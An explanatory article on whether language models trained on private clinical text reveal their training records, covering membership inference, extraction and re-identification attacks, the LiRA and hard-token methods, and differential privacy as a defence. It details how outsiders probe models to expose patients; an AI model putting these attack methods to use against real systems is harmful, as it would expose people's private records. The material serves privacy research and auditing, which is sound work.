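# Tracing private text through language-processing systems: can a protected model still reveal which records it used?

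## What it means to trace a text record

Hospitals, companies and public bodies hold private text such as clinical notes, emails and chat logs. Some use it to train language models, which are programs that learn from example text to predict the next word and can then write, summarise and answer questions. To protect the people in the text, these organisations may remove names, add random noise during training or keep documents encrypted. Tracing a record means starting with the protected model, or something it wrote, and looking for a link back to one source record, such as a note or an email.

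The word "trace" covers several kinds of link, and a protection that blocks one may do nothing to block another. In an invented example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when patients go home. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing general model, in this case until it can draft such notes itself. One of the notes concerns a woman with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, who receives an enzyme infusion every two weeks.

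### From the ward to the released model

When the doctor writes the note, it contains the woman's name, date of birth and diagnosis, and the staff who treat or bill her can read it. Other notes probably contain some of the same text, since doctors often copy passages from one note into the next. The same facts about one patient can therefore enter the training data several times.

The hospital then removes names. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes the two ways it can do this under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital deletes 18 listed kinds of identifier. Under expert determination, a specialist certifies that the risk of re-identification is minimal. Since 100,000 notes are too many to edit by hand, software does the deleting, and its quality varies a lot. *A local language model layered with rule-based and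 neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained detector that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. After this step, the hospital's data office holds both versions of the Fabry note, but the engineers who will train the model see only the cleaned one, which still mentions the disease and the infusions.

During training, the model goes through the notes several times, and each pass adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers can track its errors and the size of each adjustment. A model can start to memorise records before training has gone on too long. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose patients from 10,000 inpatient records. Word-for-word copying rose substantially by the third or fourth pass, while error on records the model had not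 seen kept falling until the seventh. A model will therefore already have memorised some of a hospital's notes if the hospital stops training when accuracy on new records is highest.

The hospital then releases the model but not the notes. If it publishes the parameters, any outsider can calculate the probability the model assigns to any text and inspect the model's inner workings. If it only runs a query service, outsiders see replies, sometimes with probabilities.

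How much of a patient's record a model reveals depends heavily on what the person querying it already knows. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 family-practice notes from 26,948 patients and asked it to write notes about some of them. When the prompt held only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, marital status and occupation, an average of 4.8% of each generated note was copied from that patient's real notes. When the prompt held the opening of the patient's latest note, the share was 85.6%.

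Finally, the hospital might keep the original notes and the model private and share only synthetic text with researchers, that is, artificial notes written by the model. If the model has memorised the Fabry note, the synthetic text can still repeat its wording.

### Membership, and how to score a test for it

Membership inference tests whether a known record was in the training data. The tester already has the text and learns only whether it was used. An insurer with a copy of the Fabry note could feed it to the hospital's model and check whether the model predicts its wording unusually well.

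An insurer who holds the note already knows the diagnosis, but testers often hold a record that lacks the sensitive fact and can learn it from membership. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) recounts the case that made this famous. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA could tell whether that person had taken part in a genetic study, using only the study's published averages and those of the general population. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then changed the rules for access to such statistics. What membership reveals depends on the collection. For the 100,000 discharge notes, it means only that the woman was once a patient. If the hospital had trained on the notes of a Fabry clinic, it would mean that she almost certainly has Fabry disease.

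A test can miss members, the records that were in the training data, or wrongly flag non-members, so one number rarely describes it well. Suppose a test gives each note a score, and a higher score means the note is more likely to be a member. Four members score 9, 7, 5 and 2, and four non-members score 8, 4, 3 and 1. If the tester flags every note that scores above 6, the test catches two of the four members, a true-positive rate of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, a false-positive rate of 25%. With a stricter cutoff of 8.5, it catches one member and flags no non-members.

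The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the test's performance across all cutoffs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member scores higher in eleven of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69. Blind guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Real tests on clinical models can come out much closer to guessing. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that it had not trained on. They scored each pair by how well the model predicted the answer, which gave an AUC of 0.54. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members (100 pairs), the test caught 1.46% of members (146 pairs). Rewording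 the pairs first made almost no difference (1.59% of members caught), so a tester does not need the exact text to get this faint signal.

Of the 246 pairs the test flagged, 59% were members. That figure depends on the even split between members and non-members. If a hospital trained a model on 100,000 notes from an archive of a million, a test with the same error rates would flag 1,460 members and 9,000 non-members, so only 14% of the flagged notes would be members.

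A low AUC doesn't prove that the hospital's records are safe either. A test could identify 100 of 10,000 members with certainty and guess at random about the rest. Its AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely better than random guessing, yet it would expose 100 patients without any false alarms. A note full of rare terms could plausibly be among those 100. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate as well as the AUC.

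### Extraction, inference, re-identification and attribution

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. The outsider doesn't need the record beforehand. A user might type the standard first lines of a discharge note, and the model might continue with the Fabry patient's history. Li and colleagues prompted their fine-tuned model with the openings of its 10,000 training records, which still contained identifiers, and the outputs reproduced 3,192 of those identifiers (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations). When the prompts grew from 50 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of outputs that matched the source for at least 30 tokens in a row rose from 2.29% to 28.17%. The same model scored 7.24% on the 500-token prompts before it had seen any of the records, so some of the overlap must be text that a model can guess.

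Li and colleagues also read 200 of the outputs by hand. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 other details that are not on the standard list of identifiers but that a patient might well want to hide, including histories of substance use and family trauma. Removing names before training would have helped with the 3,192, but much less with these 98 details.

A model can also reveal a fact without copying a sentence. If someone asks the hospital's model for a note on a woman with a certain name and birth date, and the draft mentions enzyme infusions every two weeks, a doctor will guess the disease. This is attribute inference, but not every correct guess is a leak. Anyone who learns that smoking causes cancer can infer that a smoker has a higher risk of it. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a privacy breach, because the inference works equally well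 if the smoker was never in the study.

Ronaghi and colleagues dealt with this by including a control group. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they compared patients in the training data with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Given only public facts, the model did no better on patients in the training data than on the controls. When the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, which is roughly what an appointment reminder shows, the AUC for telling patients with the diagnosis from those without it reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Across all six diagnoses, it averaged 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for their matched controls, and training caused that gap. The experiment is on the pessimistic side because the notes kept their names, every patient in the training data had at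 least one sensitive diagnosis, and the AUC covers only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

Re-identification means finding the person described in a cleaned document, and it doesn't require access to any model trained on the document. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested such an attack on 222,949 notes from a large New York hospital. They cleaned the notes with Philter, a standard tool, and trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: sex, borough, year, month, local income level and type of insurance. They then picked a patient at random from those who matched the guesses. At best, this found the right person 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common value for each fact.

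That is a small number, and it assumes an attacker with a database of every patient. But at this rate a file of 100,000 cleaned notes, one per patient, would expose about 340 people. The average probably understates the danger to the Fabry patient, because the attack ignored diagnosis when it narrowed the list of candidates. An attacker who knows that a certain woman has the disease could search the file for it and perhaps find a single match. Even without such knowledge, an attacker can learn something from a diagnosis. The model of Jiang and colleagues predicted a patient's borough with an AUC of 0.59 from the diagnosis alone and 0.78 from the whole cleaned note. The AUC from identified notes was 0.83, so cleaning removed little of the information about where patients lived.

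Attribution starts with an output and identifies the records that influenced it. For example, when the hospital's model writes a paragraph about enzyme infusions, someone asks which training notes most influenced it. Ronaghi and colleagues did a simpler version of this by searching the patient's notes for the copied passages. Of these passages, 28.7% joined pieces from more than one note. Clinical software fills notes with stock phrases, so 45% of the passages also appeared in other patients' notes, some in more than 8,000. For text like that, no single record is the source. Searching also shows only where the words occur, not which record made the model write them.

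### Two meanings of "traceability"

Much of the literature on private text uses "traceability" to mean something close to re-identification. In *How to Keep Text Private?*, Sousa and Kern (2022) reviewed 63 papers from 2016 to 2020 on privacy in deep learning for text and put traceability first among five open problems. They say an adversary who obtains a de-identified or anonymised document should be unable to trace the private version.

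Sousa and Kern judge five protections against this requirement. Sanitisation, which removes sensitive content, has no formal guarantee that tracing is impractical. De-identification replaces private details with generic substitutes, and the document stops making sense if a substitute belongs to the wrong category of word. Learned representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words and documents, can still reveal private attributes from the original text. Searchable encryption, which lets a user search encrypted documents, is rated well because breaking the encryption takes a great deal of computing power, although an attacker may still plant files and watch which searches return them. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record may change a computation's output, is the only one they credit with formal guarantees, and they expect the most progress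 from it.

These verdicts have held up reasonably well, at least on sanitisation, where the re-identification experiment in New York supports them. But they address different questions. The complaint about de-identification is that it makes text less useful, and this is still a concern. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) surveys the use of language models for de-identification and measures the clinical information that is lost. Encryption protects the stored Fabry note from a thief, but not from a user of the finished model if the hospital decrypted the notes to train it. Differential privacy covers only the computation to which the hospital applies it. If the hospital trained its model with strong differential privacy but also published the cleaned notes, the woman would be as easy to find as before.

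Tracing has a different meaning in statistical privacy theory, where Dwork and colleagues use it for deciding whether a particular person's data is in a dataset, given only what the data holder has released. The name comes from "traitor tracing", a problem in cryptography. Recent theory uses the word in the same sense. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, treat traceability and membership inference as the same thing, a procedure that takes a trained model and a data point and outputs IN or OUT.

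So the Fabry note can be traceable in one sense and not in the other. A cleaned copy that names a rare disease and a small town may lead to the woman, whether or not anyone trained a model on it. Someone testing a model might confidently label her note IN, even if the model never outputs any of it.

### Who wants a trace

The woman with Fabry disease has good reason not to want her record traced at all. Dwork and colleagues give the examples of a drug trial and an abortion clinic, where being on the list is itself the secret. OpenDP, a project that builds open-source tools for differential privacy, adds that attackers can use membership tests to help reconstruct the data. The hospital shares her interest because it has promised confidentiality and is legally bound to keep that promise.

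Suppose another patient refused permission for research use and suspects that the hospital trained a model on his notes anyway. He wants a convincing trace. In 2019, Song and Shmatikov built an audit that tells users whether a text-generating model was trained on their data. Sousa and Kern class it as a compliance check and describe it as membership inference for a whole user instead of one record.

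The technique is the same in both cases, but errors have different consequences. A snooping insurer can profit from a test that is right 59% of the time. The patient with a complaint needs a false-positive rate near zero, because a hospital would rightly dismiss an accusation based on a test that is wrong four times in ten. Any noise that the hospital adds to hide the Fabry note will also weaken his evidence.

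## Testing whether a record was in the training set

Most membership tests compute a record's score from its loss, the quantity that training reduces. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. A record's loss is the average over its tokens.

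In 2018 Yeom and colleagues proposed the simplest test, which flags a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it falls below a cutoff. Training lowers the loss on members, so they should have lower losses than non-members on average.

### Why raw loss misleads

Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Suppose the hospital's archive also holds a routine note on a hip replacement, made up mostly of stock phrases. The hospital's model has a loss of 0.85 on the hip note and 2.1 on the Fabry note, which includes a rare drug and an unusual history. A loss test flags the hip note first, even if the hospital trained the model on the Fabry note and left the hip note out.

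*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the loss test on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 kept as non-members. The test was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. A very high loss was therefore good evidence that a picture had not been used, but a very low loss was no evidence that it had. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, the loss test was right half the time.

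An outsider can correct for some of this if the hospital started from a public model. The public model was not trained on the hospital's notes, so its loss shows how hard each note was before fine-tuning. If its loss is 1.1 on the hip note and 3.0 on the Fabry note, and fine-tuning lowers these by 0.25 and 0.9, the Fabry note now ranks as the more likely training record.

This comparison helps more on some datasets than on others. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10,000 news passages and tested whether those passages could be told apart from 10,000 others. At a 1% false-positive rate, raw loss identified 5.5% of the training passages, and the comparison with the original model identified 14.7%. On Wikipedia text, the comparison raised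 the rate only from 4.1% to 5.2%, and on a second news collection it gave no improvement.

Fine-tuning a model on 100,000 discharge notes makes discharge notes in general easier to predict, including the ones the hospital left out. A 0.9 drop in loss on a note about Fabry disease is therefore weak evidence that the note was in the training set, unless the tester knows how far the loss would have fallen if the note had been left out.

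### The likelihood ratio attack

The direct way to find out is to train models both with and without the note. Carlini and colleagues built their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) on this idea. It uses reference models, which are models trained like the target on a known sample of data:

1. The tester collects text similar to the hospital's notes, draws many random training sets from it and puts the Fabry note into half of them.
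2. The tester trains one reference model on each set, copying the hospital's training recipe as closely as possible.
3. The tester records each reference model's loss on the Fabry note. The models that trained on the note form the IN group and the others form the OUT group. The tester fits a bell curve to each group.
4. The tester measures the hospital model's loss on the note and divides the height of the IN curve at that value by the height of the OUT curve. This ratio is the note's score.

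Suppose the IN models have an average loss of 2.0 on the Fabry note, the OUT models have an average of 2.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The hospital's model has a loss of 2.1. The ratio is then

e^(−0.1² / 0.08) ÷ e^(−0.5² / 0.08) = e³ ≈ 20,

so this loss is about twenty times as likely if the hospital used the note as if it did not. For the hip note, the IN models might average 0.84 and the OUT models 0.86. A loss of 0.85 lies exactly between them, the ratio is 1, and the test has nothing to go on. The ranking by raw loss has reversed.

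By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can identify more members at a given false-positive rate than one that thresholds the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces a model to one number per record and assumes that number follows a normal distribution. Losses often don't, so Carlini and colleagues first convert the model's probability p for the right answer into log(p / (1 − p)), which is closer to normal.

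The attack takes a lot of computation, though one batch of reference models can be used to test every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models for most of their datasets, with each record in the training data of half of them. They also tried a version that needs less computation and uses only OUT models, so the tester can train them before knowing which records matter. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack. On the Wikipedia model, LiRA identified 1.4% of members at the same false-positive rate. That is fourteen times as many as the loss test, but still a small share given that the model had gone over its training text 20 times.

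Later attacks need fewer reference models, and RMIA can work with one or two. In *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, Tao and Shokri (2026) treat RMIA as the state of the art to improve on. However, LiRA was more effective than RMIA in the largest comparison on language models.

### Models that read the web once

Researchers had run weak tests on large language models and strong tests on tiny ones. The weak tests often did no better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the tests or the models were responsible. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of up to 100 million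 texts and trained each model on a random half. They attacked each target model using 128 reference models, because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

They first trained the models in the usual way for large models, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter and a single pass over the data:

| Parameters (millions) | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
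| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results across sizes because the training data grew in step with the model, and they don't have a firm explanation for the differences. When they held the data fixed at about 8.3 million texts, the attack identified more members as the models grew. Training details also matter. In another experiment with a very different learning rate, the same 140-million-parameter design had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass. The table therefore doesn't show that a billion-parameter model is safer than one a tenth of its size.

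Repetition had a clearer effect. The 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design for two passes over half of that data, so that it processed the same number of tokens, the AUC rose to 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Copied passages in hospital notes could have a similar effect even if the hospital trains its model for only one pass.

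Individual texts were most at risk when the model saw them late in training, and longer texts were more exposed than short ones. The influence of earlier text tends to fade as later text changes the parameters.

Because of this dependence on order, an attack's overall performance can stay steady while its decisions about individual records change. In a later experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random order, and attacked each copy with the same reference models. The AUC hardly changed (0.752 ± 0.007), but the decisions on individual members varied a great deal. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 2% of non-members, the decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, and for 39.8% of members the attack reached different decisions on two randomly chosen copies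 at least 40% of the time. With a stricter cutoff, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 15% of the correct flags still behaved like coin flips.

An attacker has only one model to test, and correctly flagging the Fabry note exposes the patient, even if by luck. But a flag that would disappear if the hospital had shuffled its notes differently is weak evidence for a formal accusation.

### Membership compared with extraction

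In the 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack can flag a text as training data and how likely the model is to recite it. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50. The highest probability was about 0.0067, or one in 150. For most of the texts it was below 10⁻⁴³, so nobody would ever see the model produce them.

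A membership test can succeed where extraction fails, because the test measures how much a record changed a text's probability, while extraction needs the final probability to be high. Suppose that training on a text raises the probability of one 50-token passage from e⁻¹²⁰ to e⁻¹¹⁰. The passage is now about 22,000 times as likely, and a test with good reference models could detect the change, but the model is still extremely unlikely to generate the passage. Conversely, text that many people have copied, such as a famous speech, may have a high probability even if no single copy raised it much.

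These models had seen each web text once. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for several passes on a small archive can end up with one that both reveals which records it used and recites them. Li and colleagues found thousands of identifiers in the outputs they collected. Still, a hospital can't clear its model just because attempts to make it recite notes failed, since the model may still reveal which records it used.

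### Successes that had nothing to do with the model

This attack needs a lot of compute and reaches an AUC under 0.7, whereas older studies often reported about 0.8 on large pre-trained models with tests that needed little compute. Many of those older results were artefacts of how researchers chose the non-members.

Researchers could rarely see a model's training data, so they used dates to infer which records were members of the training set. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The two sets also differ in topics and writing habits, and a test may be detecting those differences instead of membership. Similarly, if a hospital trained a model on notes from 2018 and took its non-members from 2021, the word "COVID-19" would identify many of the non-members without any use of the model.

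The problem shows up in tests of a blind baseline, a classifier that sees only the texts and not the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained one on WikiMIA using only word counts. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 94.7% of the "members", far more than the best published attack on that benchmark. Because the classifier had no access to the model, its success cannot be evidence of a leak.

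Removing duplicates can cause the same problem in a subtler way. Some developers delete repeated documents only from the training data, so a rare document that appears twice is reduced to one copy in the training half but keeps both copies in the held-out half. Benchmark builders have tried to fix this by deleting held-out texts that overlap with the training data, but that shifts the mixture in another direction. On some of the resulting splits, a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

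Choosing the member texts at random ensures that members and non-members come from the same distribution. Hayes and colleagues did this by drawing random halves of a pool, and auditors do it on a smaller scale when they insert canaries, which are made-up records, at random. Wang and colleagues did it with Pythia, a family of open models that others had already trained. Pythia's makers published the training data in the order the models saw it, along with copies of the models saved during training. Wang and colleagues took the copy saved at step 97,000, more than 95% of the way through the first pass over the data, and treated text from before that step as member data and text from after it as non-member data. Because the order was random, the two sets come from the same distribution.

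A check of the split used four kinds of blind classifier, each trained on 4,000 texts from either side, and their AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505. Six published attacks were then run on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the 30 combinations had an AUC significantly above 0.5, and the highest was 0.513. At a 1% false-positive rate, one attack identified 2.5% of members on the smallest model but only 0.6% on the largest, below the 1% expected from guessing.

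None of the six attacks uses reference models, because Wang and colleagues couldn't afford to train dozens of models of this kind. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Hayes and colleagues. Together, the two results suggest that a single pass over a huge web collection leaves a faint trace of an average text, which an outsider can detect only at great expense. Some types of text may be easier to detect, and Wang and colleagues mention computer code as a likely case.

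### Fine-tuned models leak much more

A hospital trains on thousands of notes instead of billions of pages, and it usually makes several passes over them. An outsider may also be able to download the model the hospital started from. Three attacks from 2026 exploit these conditions, and all three are motivated by the same problem with averages.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared token losses before and after fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on texts used in the fine-tuning and by 0.331 on other texts, a small gap. In both groups, the loss fell much further on a few tokens because they were part of the vocabulary shared across the dataset. In a hospital, such a token might be the name of a drug that appears in thousands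 of notes. If the loss falls by 0.05 on each of 99 tokens in a note and by 6 on the drug name, the drug name raises the average fall from 0.05 to 0.11. This increase doesn't help show whether the note was used.

One attack slides a window of a few tokens along the text and checks, at each position, whether the fine-tuned model has a lower loss on the window than the original model. Each window counts equally, however large the difference, so a single drug name can affect only the few windows that contain it. The score is the share of windows where the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, averaged over several window lengths, and a higher score suggests that the record was in the training set. Across eleven datasets, the attack identified 14.6% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

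The other two attacks look only at tokens that the model predicts poorly, because training pushes hardest on these. Each training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives the next word of a stock phrase a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05. If it gives the name of the enzyme 0.02, the push is 0.98. A member's difficult tokens therefore get strong direct pushes, while the scores of a non-member's difficult tokens change only through what the model learned from other notes.

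Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, select the tokens with the lowest probabilities and compute the share that became more likely after fine-tuning. Ilić and colleagues use the tokens where the model's top guess is wrong, and divide the total increase in log-probability at those positions by the total decrease. A record with increases of 0.9 and 0.3 and a decrease of 0.4 scores 1.2 / 0.4 = 3. Their attack, EZ-MIA, requires one run of the fine-tuned model, one run of the original, and no training.

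The table gives the share of members that each kind of test detected at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column gives results for the study's difficult-token method.

| Study | Model and data | Raw loss | Loss against original model | Difficult tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 4.1% | 5.2% | 66.3% |
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, news | 5.5% | 14.7% | 82.6% |
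| Ilić and colleagues | Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) with LoRA, news | 1.9% | 5.5% | 17.6% |
| Jawad and colleagues | Llama-3.2 (1 billion), clinical notes | 31.5% | 38.8% | 42.5% |
| Jawad and colleagues | Llama-3.2 (1 billion), synthetic clinical notes | 2.3% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Jawad and colleagues | GPT-2, clinical notes | 2.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% |

The gains vary across datasets. On the first set of clinical notes, the raw loss test caught 31.5% of members, and the refinement raised that by about a third. Raw loss rarely does that well, and running a classifier with no access to the model on the same two halves would help to show how much of the 31.5% comes from the model. On the synthetic notes, the refinement tripled the share caught, but only to 8.2%. On a set of film reviews, the simple comparison with the original model had a higher AUC than the hard-token method.

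The most useful result for a hospital concerns LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same news passages with and without LoRA. At a 1% false-positive rate, EZ-MIA identified 82.6% of GPT-2's training passages after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA. For the much larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. LoRA helped at every model size but protected the larger model less well, and Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting.

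The same comparison also largely addresses the concern about artefacts. If the members and non-members had differed in some obvious way, the attack should still have separated them after LoRA training. On GPT-2 its AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.553, so most of what it detected must have come from how the model was trained.

Stopping training early doesn't give the same protection. On a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, EZ-MIA identified 54.1% of members after one pass over the training data and 90.2% after three. The non-members it wrongly flagged were short, averaging 94 tokens against 363 for non-members in general, so a two-line nursing entry is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a full discharge note.

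Nemecek and colleagues' earlier test of Llemr was based on loss. Given these results, the few members it caught may reflect the weakness of the test as much as the safety of the model.

All three attacks need the probability of every token, but hiding the probabilities doesn't prevent every attack. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record, put them to the fine-tuned model and counted the correct answers. The average AUC was 0.873 over six models and four datasets, and 0.815 on synthetic medical records. Their rule flags a record if the model gets at least two answers right. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least two right 26% of the time and all four right about 0.4% of the time. Four questions are therefore too few to reach a 0.1% false-positive rate, even if the rule required four correct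 answers, although an attacker could ask more.

### What a flag is worth

As with the Llemr test, the chance that a flag is correct depends on what share of the tested records are members. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report true-positive and false-positive rates because an attacker often doesn't know that share, but anyone who wants to act on a flag has to estimate it.

Suppose a data broker holds 100,000 clinical notes from many sources, and a hospital trained a model on 1,000 of them. The broker's test catches 5% of the notes used in training and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 50 training notes and 99 others, so only 50 of the 149 flags, or about one in three, are correct.

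The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that a note is a member start at 1 to 99, and a flag multiplies them by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 5 / 0.1 = 50. That gives odds of 50 to 99, again a probability of about one in three. A LiRA score multiplies the odds in the same way. If the broker had picked the Fabry note at random, its ratio of 20 would raise the odds to 20 to 99, a chance of about 17% that the hospital had used it, so the score that looked convincing above would still probably be a false alarm.

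The same sum turns EZ-MIA's results on the news passages into something easier to judge. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, and with one member per hundred candidates, the flags would be right this often:

| Model and fine-tuning method | Members caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with LoRA | 0.1% | 1% |
| Llama-2 with LoRA | 4.3% | 30% |
| GPT-2, all parameters | 33.1% | 77% |
| Llama-2, all parameters | 98.1% | 91% |

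With LoRA on GPT-2, a flag is useless to the broker because flagged candidates are no more likely to be members than the one in a hundred expected by chance. With ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2, nine flags in ten are correct. These figures are uncertain because a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 10,000 non-members is only ten records, so two or three more mistakes would noticeably change the last column.

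Background knowledge can matter more than a better attack. If only one candidate in a thousand were a member, less than 5% of the broker's flags would be right. But if a former patient knows that the hospital trained on half of its notes from the year of his stay, his note has a 50% chance of being a member before he runs the test, and a flag from the same test would be right 98% of the time.

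## What differential privacy promises about one record

Differential privacy limits what any membership test can find, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Without that limit, a model that resists today's best test may fail against next year's. Differential privacy adds randomness to training, so a hospital that trains on the Fabry note gets a model it would have been almost as likely to get without the note.

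Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one individual's record, and for any set E of possible results,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

M(S) is the model produced by training on S. It varies from run to run, and the probabilities refer only to that randomness. E can be any property of the model, such as giving the words "enzyme infusion" a probability above 1% after a certain prompt. If 1% of training runs without the Fabry note produce such a model, then, ignoring δ, at most 1.1% of runs with the note can do so at ε = 0.1, and at most 7.4% at ε = 2. The guarantee also holds with S and S′ swapped, so the same factor limits how much rarer the note can make a result.

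The term δ allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. A hospital that published one randomly chosen note out of 100,000 in full would meet the definition with an ε of practically 0 and a δ of 1/100,000, because each note has only that chance of being published. Abadi and colleagues, who developed the usual method of private training, therefore want δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

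The guarantee holds even against an outsider who has the model's parameters and knows every other record in the data. The limits on privacy loss add up across models, so if the hospital releases two models trained on the same notes, each with ε = 2, the total ε is at most 4.

### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, a program repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the model to predict that example better. The program then moves the parameters by the average of these gradients. DP-SGD, as set out by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, changes this as follows:

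1. The program puts each note into the batch at random, with a fixed probability such as 1%.
2. It computes the gradient of each note in the batch and measures its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). If the length exceeds a limit C, it scales the gradient down to length C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to every entry, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the parameters.
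4. An accounting program keeps track of the privacy cost over all the steps.

Suppose C = 1, σ = 4 and the batch holds about 1,000 notes. The Fabry note has rare words that the model predicts badly, so its gradient might have a length of 5. Clipping cuts it to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 4 then hides it. But if 900 of the notes share a stock phrase, and each pushes the parameters by 0.5 in the same direction, the total push is 450, which the noise hardly affects. The model can therefore learn what discharge notes have in common while learning very little from any one of them.

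Every training step leaks a little, and the calculated total, ε, depends partly on the method used to add up the leaks. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data, with a 1% batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier theorem gave an ε of 9.34. Their own method, which tracks the whole distribution of the leak at each step, gave 1.26 for the same training and the same model. Two hospitals that report very different values of ε may therefore have protected their patients equally well.

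### The limit on membership tests

The limit on membership tests follows from the definition in one step. Let E be the set of all models for which some test would flag the Fabry note as a member. If the hospital used the note, the probability of landing in E is the test's true-positive rate. If it left the note out, that probability is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

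The definition covers every set E, so it limits the two error rates of any test for whether a record was used. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to this limit.

At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most 7.4% of members. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so a test that wrongly flags 0.01% of non-members can catch up to 30% of members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit. Applying the definition to the notes that the test does not flag gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 and 1% false positives, that limit is still 99.97% of members.

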